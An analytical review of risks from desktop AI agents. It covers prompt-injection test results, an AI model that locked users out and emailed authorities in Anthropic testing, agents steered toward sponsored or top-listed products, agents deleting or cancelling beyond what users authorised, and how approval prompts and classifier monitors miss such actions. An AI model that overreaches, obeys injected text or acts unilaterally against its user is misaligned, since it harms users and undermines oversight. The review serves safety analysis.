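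Although none of the 720 attempts succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range) if the attempts were all independent. But they were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, and a model that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. If each scenario counts as one attempt, the upper end is about 4%.

Anthropic paid for the test and published the results, which favored its own models, so the test's design deserves scrutiny. The attacks had been tuned on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they should have been at least as effective against the newer Claude models as against Sol, unless Anthropic had trained away the weaknesses they relied on. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test did not cover the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Sol did worse on browser tasks, so this may have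 affected its score. OpenAI also released a new version of its automatic reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results in August, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change them.

A more serious limit is that the attacks were fixed in advance. A real attacker can install the same product and rewrite the text until it works, as Zenity did with Comet. A low score may only mean that the attacks were old. In Li and colleagues' comparison of tests, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 fell for no more than 1% of the attacks in two older tests, but on OpenClaw both saved malicious content in over 60% of the new cases.

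### Results since July

OpenAI's own figures for Sol are close to the 5.83%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in an August update, indirect attacks succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time. In these attacks, the instructions arrive in material the agent reads. The smaller models Terra and Luna did slightly better, at 3.32% and 2.94%. These are averages over OpenAI's test environments, so they don't give the chance that a particular user will suffer an attack.

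An independent test from October covers more models, but mostly older or smaller ones. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models long tasks on a simulated computer and hid instructions in places such as file names, documents and the output of commands. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% for the best model to 41.9% for the worst. No model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time, so even when an attack fails, the user may never learn that somebody tried.

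Nguyen and colleagues also compared defences on a set of cases where attacks succeeded especially often. When separate models screened text for danger, about 44% of attacks still succeeded. Warning the agent in its instructions cut the rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but it also made some models worse at legitimate work. Written rules helped less in the OpenClaw study, perhaps because the attacker's text was in the agent's own files, where it carried as much authority as the rules. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a public competition with over 8,000 successful attacks, including at least one against each of the 13 models.

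The most direct challenge to Anthropic's result came three weeks after its publication, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. He says the attack works 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026). It gets the agent to run harmful code from a download without the model following a stranger's instruction, so it isn't strictly a prompt injection. The Trajectory Labs evaluation tested only injected instructions, so it would not have covered this attack.

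## When the agent serves its maker, a seller or the public instead of its user

An agent can work against its user even if no outsider interferes. The user sets the task, but the maker trains the model, chooses the default settings, writes the data terms and decides how the product earns money. A company that earns commissions has a reason to make its agent favour the sellers that pay them. To prove a conflict of interest, somebody has to show that the product acted on this incentive and that the user ended up worse off.

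### The browser files in Claude Desktop

In April 2026, the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff found a file from Anthropic in the settings folder of his Brave browser. He had installed Claude Desktop, Anthropic's Mac app, but never Claude's browser extension. He published his complaint on his website, That Privacy Guy, under the title *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*.

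The file is a short text that does nothing without two other pieces of software:

1. Claude Desktop writes the file into the browser's folder. The file names a helper program inside the Claude app and three extensions that may start it.
2. If the browser has none of those extensions, nothing further happens.
3. If the user adds one, the extension can start the helper, which runs outside the browser's sandbox with the user's rights. Claude can then open tabs, read pages, fill in forms and use any site where the user is logged in.

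Hanff acknowledges that the file by itself gave Anthropic no access to his browsing. He objects that the app prepared the access without asking. On a second Mac, he found identical files for seven browsers, only two of which were installed. The app's logs recorded 31 rounds of installation, and Hanff reports that a deleted file returns the next time the app starts.

Hanff calls this dormant spyware. Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) rejects that label but criticises the silent installation because it gives attackers more to exploit. According to eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026), the security researcher Noah Kenney also confirmed the behaviour and disagreed with the label. Malwarebytes and Kenney are right about the label, since nobody has shown that the files collect anything.

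Some of Hanff's supporting arguments are weak. He cites Anthropic's finding that 23.6% of prompt injections succeeded against its browser extension, but that was the rate without safeguards. With safeguards it was 11.2%, and both figures apply only to people who use the extension. He also says Anthropic installed files for browsers it doesn't support, but the page he quotes is about Claude Code, which he insists is a different product. The AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic's Claude Desktop Secretly Installs Browser Backdoor on macOS*, goes further than Hanff and claims that unauthorised access to browsers occurred.

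The files probably existed to make a new feature work smoothly. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* date Claude Desktop's browser control to 18 December 2025, two days before the oldest file on Hanff's second Mac.

Malwarebytes found no public answer from Anthropic by 22 April, and eWeek found none by 27 April. In That Privacy Guy's *Media coverage since the initial post*, Hanff published a formal demand that Anthropic remove the files within 72 hours and not reinstall them until the user adds the extension. He argued that EU law requires companies to get consent before storing such files on someone's device.

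It isn't clear whether Anthropic then changed anything. Antiy CERT's *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels* (2026) says that the company later added an authorisation prompt but left the underlying permissions unchanged. Antiy, a Chinese security firm, gives no date or version number, and its report ends by promoting Chinese desktop agents. Anthropic's list of changes to Claude Desktop for 5 to 23 June doesn't mention the files, though the company could have changed them before or after. According to Constantin's *Claude now has its own browser* (2026), Claude Cowork has had its own browser since August and no longer needs the extension, so the files may matter less now, though that browser is also on by default.

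The case proves that Anthropic put the convenience of its feature ahead of users' say over what goes into their browsers, though not that anybody read a user's data that way. Asking first would have been easy. Hanff suggests writing the file only when the user installs the extension, and only for that browser. OpenClaw's *Get started* describes a similar approach on a Mac, where the user has to approve copying the browser cookies that keep them logged in and chooses which open tabs to share.

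### What the maker may do with the files it receives

A desktop agent can't do its task without sending the text of files to the company that runs its model, so the user has little reason to object to this. The conflict is over what the company keeps and what else it does with the text.

Anthropic's consumer terms of August 2025 let the company train models on users' chats and coding sessions if their settings allow it, and keep that data for up to five years instead of 30 days. The notice announcing the change had the training permission switched on by default. OpenAI has also trained on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out, but has excluded business customers' data by default.

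Memory follows the same pattern. In August 2026, Anthropic extended Claude's memory to Cowork sessions in the cloud. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, memory is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans and off for companies on the Team and Enterprise plans. Memory leaves out topics such as health and beliefs unless the user includes them, and users can edit or delete what Claude remembers.

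OpenClaw users are subject to the terms of whichever company's model they connect. Copilot will have a switch for reading files, but the switch doesn't determine how long Microsoft may keep the text.

None of this shows that a maker has used household documents against their owners. Memory also saves users from explaining the same things twice. But companies, whose lawyers read the terms before signing, get the more protective setting by default, while a person who lets an agent sort bank statements has to find it first.

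### Paid and first-listed offers

Advertising gives makers a more direct reason to favour someone other than the user. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and they reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) describes how users could avoid the ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day.

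*Just Ask for a Table* summarises a study by Wu and colleagues of how 23 leading models respond when the company running an assistant tells them to favour a sponsor. After a soft nudge to do so, most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. The researchers wrote the nudge themselves, so the study shows that these models would follow such an instruction, but not that any company gives one. An ad beside an answer doesn't prove that the answer is biased either.

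*Just Ask for a Table* also tested a remedy, a request of about thirty tokens from the user, on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI. The request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on the open-source models and to zero on OpenAI's. It helps less when the agent makes the purchase itself, because the user may never see the alternatives. People also use it only if they suspect a problem.

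In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 2,012 real shoppers, comparing a persuasive chatbot with ordinary search placement as ways to promote sponsored e-books. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that the chatbot led substantially more people to choose the sponsored books. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and the researchers found no significant sign that the chatbot's customers valued their books less, so this measure didn't show that the steering harmed them. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, and a real advertiser may have more reason to push a bad book than a good one.

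An agent can also favour certain sellers without being told to. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an imitation online shop and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash pick products from a grid of two rows and four columns. For each of eight product types, such as toothpaste and washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each separately.

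Their statistical model gives a score for each position on the page, and the chance of a product being chosen rises exponentially with its score. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to the score, so a product there is e^1.224 = 3.4 times as likely to be picked as an identical one directly below it. If all eight products were identical, the two rows should get 50% of the purchases each. The estimates imply something else:

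| Model | Purchases from the top row if all products are identical |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% |

GPT-4.1 is also much more likely to choose products in the left-hand column. By the same calculation, it would buy the product in the top left corner 37% of the time, three times the 12.5% expected by chance. Telling an agent to ignore position didn't significantly reduce the effect.

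The shop decides what goes in the top row, so it could sell that position or give it to its own brand. The models were less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored", but they favoured those labelled "Overall Pick", which is the shop's own endorsement. The result for "Sponsored" labels doesn't necessarily contradict the one for sponsored flights. A label on a web page is information about a product, whereas an instruction from the company running the assistant tells the model how to do its job. A model could count the label against a product and still follow the company's instruction.

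Sellers can exploit these preferences without paying the shop or the maker. Allouah and colleagues had another AI agent rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the buying agents. A single rewrite significantly raised sales of the product in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), agents reacted to ratings, prices and nudges far more strongly than people did. OpenAI's o4 Mini had an 81-percentage-point bias toward the higher-rated product, though customer ratings are often a poor guide to quality.

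Response speed can matter even more. In *Magentic Marketplace*'s (2025) simulated market, agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first every time. *PriceBench* (2026) puts the resulting advantage of speed over quality at 10 to 30 times.

These experiments tested the underlying models in made-up shops or conversations, not desktop agents that consumers can buy, and several of the models are now old. Allouah and colleagues found that one update to Gemini moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so the exact percentages may not last. A preference for the top row could still cost a user money, since an agent that buys printer ink unattended reads the same kind of product list.

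### An agent that reports its user

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a model that acted against its user for the public's benefit. The testers gave the model access to a command line, put it in situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, and told it to take initiative or act boldly. Opus 4 often did so, including by locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to the media and law enforcement. In one example, it worked for an invented drug company, found evidence of falsified clinical trials and emailed the US authorities.

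These were tests that used instructions few people would give an assistant. Anthropic noted that earlier models had done the same thing less readily, and it advised users to be careful with prompts that invite bold action. It also warned that the agent could intervene wrongly if its information was incomplete or misleading.

In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues later found that model families differed widely in how often they reported wrongdoing. Agents reported more often when told to act morally, and less often when they had a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. A household agent with a clear chore is therefore probably less likely to report anyone than the agent in Anthropic's example. Anthropic's own tests with Petri, an automated auditing tool it released in October 2025, support its warning about misfires.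 Some models tried to report companies for explicitly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets.

The argument for letting agents report wrongdoing is that the victims have no say in which assistant the user chooses. The patients in the invented drug trial can't protect themselves, and most people would want a human employee who found the data to warn somebody. An agent may also be the only one besides the culprit to read the files.

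The argument against letting agents report their users is mainly about mistakes. Suppose a million people use an agent and 100 of them have evidence of a serious crime on their computers. The agent recognises 99% of the real cases and wrongly suspects only one innocent person in a thousand. It would report 99 guilty people and about 1,000 innocent ones, so ten out of eleven reports would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but the problem remains whenever serious crime is rare among users. Files also lack context, so a novelist's notes about a poisoning, or a lawyer's copies of a client's fraudulent invoices, could look like evidence against the computer's owner. An attacker could also plant false evidence for the agent to find.

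In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says that Claude should, for now, practically rule out reporting severe misconduct without authorisation. It accepts that such reports might in principle be right, but says that Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet and that society has no arrangements for them. This seems right for an agent on a home computer, which can instead refuse to continue and tell the user why. That avoids taking part in the harm and does little damage if the suspicion is wrong.

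Even if an agent doesn't report its user, its maker can. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer ChatGPT conversations to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Human review comes before any referral, but the police can still receive what a user wrote in a private conversation.

### A duty of loyalty

People who act on someone else's behalf often owe that person a legal duty of loyalty. An estate agent selling a client's house, for example, can't take a secret payment from the buyer. Legal scholars have proposed extending this duty to technology companies. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies which collect personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with obligations to their users like those of doctors and lawyers. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed banning a company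 from designing products or using data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who entrust themselves to it.

Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, works with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on Loyal Agents, a project to develop legal and technical standards for AI agents that act in the consumer's interest.

For a desktop agent, such a duty would rule out secret commissions and would probably require the maker to ask before changing other companies' programs. Sellers could still use AI. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a buyer's assistant shouldn't work as "a merchant's commission engine", and that merchants should run separate agents that openly represent them.

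A rule that only required disclosure would be weaker. A user who knows that an agent earns commissions still can't tell whether a particular recommendation was honest, because every statement in it may be true. Regulators or consumer groups could test the agent by repeating the same purchase with different sponsors. If its choice changes with the sponsor while the products stay the same, the agent isn't loyal to the user.

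Lina Khan and David Pozen argue in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that a business that depends on advertising can't easily put its users first as well. A vague duty of loyalty might let such a company call itself loyal without changing what it does. This objection is weaker for an agent that people pay for, since the maker earns money by keeping them satisfied, but free agents will probably need ads or some other source of income.

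An agent's loyalty to its user also needs limits. An agent that does everything its user wants will write fake reviews, harass a former partner or help hide income from a tax office. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to refuse orders that would break the law, much as a human agent must obey the law while working for someone else.

That limit doesn't require the agent to report its user. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer mustn't help a client commit fraud, but may reveal the client's secrets only in a few situations, such as to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. A desktop agent could already refuse to help with fraud. To decide whether to reveal a secret, it would have to judge whether harm is reasonably certain. Lawyers find that hard even when they have met the client, and it is harder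 for a model that has only read the user's files.

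## Asking the user, or a second model, before each action

When an agent is about to do harm because of a mistake, a lost instruction or an outsider's text, the harness can still hold the action until the user or a second model approves it. In Claude Code, the user normally made this decision until August 2026, when Anthropic switched to a second model by default. The company justifies the change mainly with an experiment in which people approved about six out of seven dangerous commands.

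### What a permission prompt shows

A permission prompt usually shows the command the agent will run if the user approves. The user needs to know what the command will do to their files, and often can't tell from reading it.

In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. Codex then asked for permission to run a shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, replaced the word, and searched the file for both words. The script was harmless, but a user who can't read shell code has no way to tell. The prompt also had an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, the script's editing command. A user who chose it to save time would have let Codex edit other files in the same way without asking.

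Short commands can be just as hard to judge. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally removes the leftovers of an earlier build and then builds the program again. A file in the project, the Makefile, determines what `clean` removes. In one of the paper's two sample projects, `clean` deletes a folder of disposable files, and in the other it deletes the source code and the version history. The prompt would be identical in both, so even an expert would have to open the Makefile before answering.

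The deletion script that followed 614 links out of a test folder had the same problem. An approval prompt would have named the right folder, so a careful user would probably have approved the script.

### Approval fatigue

Most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless, so users who read each one come to see little reason to keep reading. Their attention declines, which is known as approval fatigue, and after a while they click "Allow" out of habit.

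In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the new default. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval instead of single commands.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence that users review commands carelessly, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, because it shows that the same users do object to some of what they are asked to approve. But people can reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

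Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts wear people out. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts bypassed. About 62% of users have bypassed them or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Nearly half of command-line users have written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules cover programs that can run almost any code.

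A user who has written such a rule still gets some prompts, so it may feel as if the protection is on.

### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then tested auto mode's action classifier on the same commands.

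The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, testers and auto mode both stopped 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither stopped the other 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
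|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and models, so a tired person is a poor backup for auto mode.

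The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain some of the drop unless the researchers chose at random when to plant the command.

Fatigue can't account for most of the failures, though. Early in the session, when the testers had answered few prompts, they let through five out of six dangerous commands. They may already have had the habit of clicking "Allow", or may not have understood the prompts.

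The testers may also not have cared very much, since the files belonged to the study and they lost nothing by approving a deletion. Someone with ten years of family photos at risk has more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and Anthropic describes them as professionals. A person who has never used a command line might care more about the files but have more trouble understanding the prompt. It is therefore hard to tell whether the figure for a household would be higher or lower than 13.6%.

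Anthropic's study also doesn't report how often the testers, or auto mode, stopped ordinary commands in the same sessions, though a reviewer has to let those through. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode clearly doesn't block everything in practice, but the evidence for how rarely it blocks harmless actions comes from an earlier test.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since an agent that can work for hours without stopping to ask is worth more to customers. But the gap of 800 to 6 is too large to be an accident, and I expect an independent study would find a gap in the same direction.

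### How auto mode decides

Auto mode doesn't put every action to the classifier. In Claude Code, an action goes through these steps:

1. Reading and searching files goes ahead without a check. So does anything that the user's own narrow rules allow, such as running a particular program that tidies code. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit almost anything.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead.
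3. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, connected services and changes to files outside the project.
4. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it blocks, a second stage reasons through the same case and can overrule the first.
5. If the action remains blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a screen on which to ask, it stops.

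The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because the agent might write a persuasive excuse for a bad action. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls, because those can contain an outsider's instructions. Without those results, if the agent deletes "job abc123", the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

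Under the rules, the classifier should count only what the user asked for as authorised. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete a whole batch of branches (parallel versions of a project), and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order. An Anthropic employee once asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the account. Auto mode blocked the attempt because the role went far beyond the request.

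For some actions, the user's consent in the chat isn't enough. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Why the error rates differ

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the same product's classifier had missed 9 of 52 real overreaching actions, or 17%. The August study implies a lower miss rate of 11%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier had blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees.

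Part of the difference could be chance. With only 52 cases, a measured rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also improved the classifier in between, for instance by giving it more information about whether the agent is sending code to a public or private destination.

The more important difference is that the August testers saw commands that were clearly dangerous and unrelated to their task, while the 52 actions came from sessions in which Claude was trying to do what an employee wanted and went too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said covered the action. For example, "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) sounds like permission to tidy, but it doesn't mention overwriting the shared history. A planted command should be easier to judge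 because nothing the user said even partly permits it.

The 17% figure leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, because the 52 actions in the test came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later.

To see how these rates combine, suppose an agent carries out 10,000 actions over several months, ten of them dangerous.

| Who checks | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that run | Ordinary actions blocked |
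|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A person who performs like the testers | 1.4 | 8.6 | unknown |
| Auto mode, March figures | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| Auto mode, 89% from the August study | 8.9 | 1.1 | 40, if unchanged |

At five seconds per prompt, the person would spend almost 14 hours answering 10,000 of them.

With the March figures, auto mode blocks about 48 actions, and 40 of those blocks are mistakes. A mistaken block usually requires only a second attempt, whereas failing to block a deletion can mean losing the files. But a user who finds that five out of six blocks are unnecessary may start overruling them, which would be another form of approval fatigue.

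The table also shows why a good classifier doesn't make an agent safe over a long period. If each dangerous action has a 17% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. With an 11% miss rate, it is about 69%.

### Evidence from flagged sessions and attacks

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

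This comparison wasn't randomised. Auto mode was still a research preview at the time (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), so its users had chosen to use it. They may have been more experienced than other users, or may have given their agents different work.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the share of all sessions with serious harm would be 0.063% for manual approval and 0.072% for auto mode, so manual approval would have the lower rate. These flagging rates are made up, and the true ones may well favour auto mode, but without the true rates the comparison can't show which is safer.

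Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British firm that tests AI models for safety, try to defeat the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against a first set of attacks, and Apollo then tested it on a second set that Anthropic hadn't seen. On the second set, the new version of auto mode caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Using unseen attacks makes this test fairer than most, though Anthropic chose the tester and published the result. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, which Anthropic also commissioned, no prompt injection succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode.

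The commissioned tests and Anthropic's own all leave auto mode looking good. Two academic teams reached less comfortable results.

### The 128-scenario test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on requests where the user's aim was clear but the exact target was not. They wrote 128 prompts for four system administration tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. A typical request gave a ticket number and asked the agent to cancel "my stale job" when there were similar jobs belonging to other people. For each prompt, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to act on.

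Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the prompts in auto mode and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81% (95% confidence range 73.8% to 87.4%).

More than a third of the 253 actions were of types that auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. Of the actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones, so leniency alone doesn't explain its errors. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without it.

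Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also used a language model to judge each action, which leaves some room for error. A person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April.

The result still matters for ordinary users, who tend to make vague requests about their files. Someone might ask an agent to "get rid of the old scans" on a shared family computer, where the same folder holds other people's scans. The test resembles that request more closely than a study of clearly dangerous commands does, though its 81% miss rate shouldn't be taken as an estimate for home use.

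### Judging the effect instead of the command

Wu and colleagues argue that approval tools fail largely because they judge a command by its text. Their system, Caper, first runs each shell command in a closed copy of the agent's working environment, records which files changed and which connections the command tried to make, and sends a short report to a second model. If that model rejects the command, Caper restores the environment to its earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

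The tests used two sets of tasks. The first consists of 682 ordinary development requests that can lead to harm. In the second, the user asks the agent to run a tool that also destroys a file, but this isn't apparent from the command.

| Check, all with the same agent inside Claude Code except the first | Ordinary requests ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
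| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper in place of auto mode's classifier | 10.0% | 6.9% |

To check for needless blocking, the researchers paired each hidden-harm task with a harmless twin that had the same request and command. Caper blocked 2.0% of the twins when it ran inside Claude Code. When the approving model had to predict the effects instead of observing them, it prevented about as much harm but blocked 61.8% of the twins.

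Wu and colleagues didn't test auto mode as Anthropic sells it. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and another company's model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. They also built both Caper and the second set of tasks, so it isn't surprising that Caper did best on those tasks. Caper can undo only what happens inside the copy. It can't recall an email, so it has to cut off the network during the trial run. The approach is still promising for an agent that works on files, because "should these 40 photos disappear?" is much easier to answer than "is this script safe?"

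### Auto mode outside programming

In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It said it would email administrators of larger organisations before changing the default there. On the same page, Anthropic said its safety data is specifically for Claude Code. Auto mode's automatic check, which Anthropic had tested mainly on programmers' work, is therefore becoming the default for people doing other tasks, such as sorting receipts.

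Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. But most of these users understand the commands and keep their work under version control.

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes three modes that users can choose from in the company's office agent. In Manual, Claude asks before it acts. In Auto, an automated check reviews its actions. In Skip, with a few exceptions, Claude doesn't ask and its actions aren't checked.

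Connectors, the links to outside services such as email, have their own settings. If a user sets a connector's tool to "Always allow", Auto mode also skips the automated check for that tool, unless the connector marks it as destructive. People who chose "Always allow" to avoid repeated questions may not realise this. The "Always ask" setting makes Claude ask before each use of a tool in every mode, but Anthropic is still introducing it and warns that Claude may be able to get the same information with another tool.

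Cowork also asks before permanently deleting files. For work involving money, messages in the user's name or important files, Anthropic advises people to watch closely and review what Claude does, or to consider switching to Manual. This advice is sensible, but the tester study suggests that a person who switches to Manual and then clicks "Allow" a hundred times may be less protected than before.

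Auto is the default mode in the newer browser side panel. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude always needs the user's explicit permission to change permission settings, grant another service access or enter sensitive information on a website. The guide also lists actions prohibited in every mode, including purchases, account creation and permanent deletions. These prohibitions are inconvenient for users who want an agent to shop for them, but they don't depend on anyone reading a permission prompt.

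### OpenAI's reviewer and confirmation tests

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, auto-review, but it covers fewer actions than Anthropic's. Wu and colleagues explain that, with Codex's default sandbox, auto-review checks only requests to go beyond the workspace. The sandbox limits what happens inside, so the reviewer has fewer decisions to make, but it can't catch a bad deletion within the workspace.

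Auto-review made GPT-5.6 Sol safer in both the Trajectory Labs evaluation and an internal OpenAI test that Tenten reported second-hand. However, 9to5Mac editor Zac Hall writes that OpenAI at one point withheld this automatic approval from the most powerful version of GPT-5.6 as a precaution.

OpenAI also trains its models to ask the user before certain actions, and tests whether they do. The model receives a written policy on when to ask, so OpenAI can change the policy without retraining the model, and developers can adapt it to their own products. OpenAI published these scores in July 2026 for models operating a computer:

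| Model (higher scores are better) | Asking about payments | Asking about high-stakes messages | Other confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

If a score is the share of test cases in which the model handled the confirmation correctly, Sol failed in about one in fifty financial cases and about one in fourteen cases under "other confirmations". At the financial rate, someone whose agent makes one payment a week could expect about one mishandled confirmation a year.

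Real conditions may be harder, as Sol's unauthorised transactions in OpenAI's simulated office work suggest. The confirmation also depends entirely on the model asking for it, and a model that scores 0.98 will sometimes fail to ask. If a bank transfer must never happen without the user's approval, the harness or the bank has to require that approval.

### Which decisions should stay with the user

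Users should still make some decisions, despite the results of the tester study. A classifier can't determine which of two versions of a will is the signed one, or whether a sister still wants the photos in the folder called "old". In both Anthropic's misses and the test by Ji and colleagues, the difficulty was working out what the user had authorised, which only the user knows for certain.

Passing every doubtful case on to the user could stop fewer dangerous actions than letting the classifier's second stage decide. In March, the classifier's cautious first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and 93.4% of overreaching ones. In the example with 10,000 actions, that would produce about 850 needless prompts and 9 useful ones. If the user then performed like the testers, they would stop one or two of the nine dangerous actions, while the second stage alone would stop eight.

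The questions therefore have to be few. Good candidates are actions that nobody can take back and that don't come up often:

- permanently deleting files or emails;
- paying, or agreeing to pay;
- sending a message in the user's name to someone new, or one with private documents attached;
- giving another person or program lasting access to an account.

The questions should also describe the action's effect. Anyone can answer "Permanently delete 214 files, including 37 photos that exist nowhere else?", but not everyone can answer a prompt that shows `rm -rf` followed by a long folder name. The harness would need to count the files and check for copies itself, since an agent that has misunderstood the task may also describe it wrongly. It is not yet known whether people would read such a question more carefully, because Anthropic's testers saw only commands.

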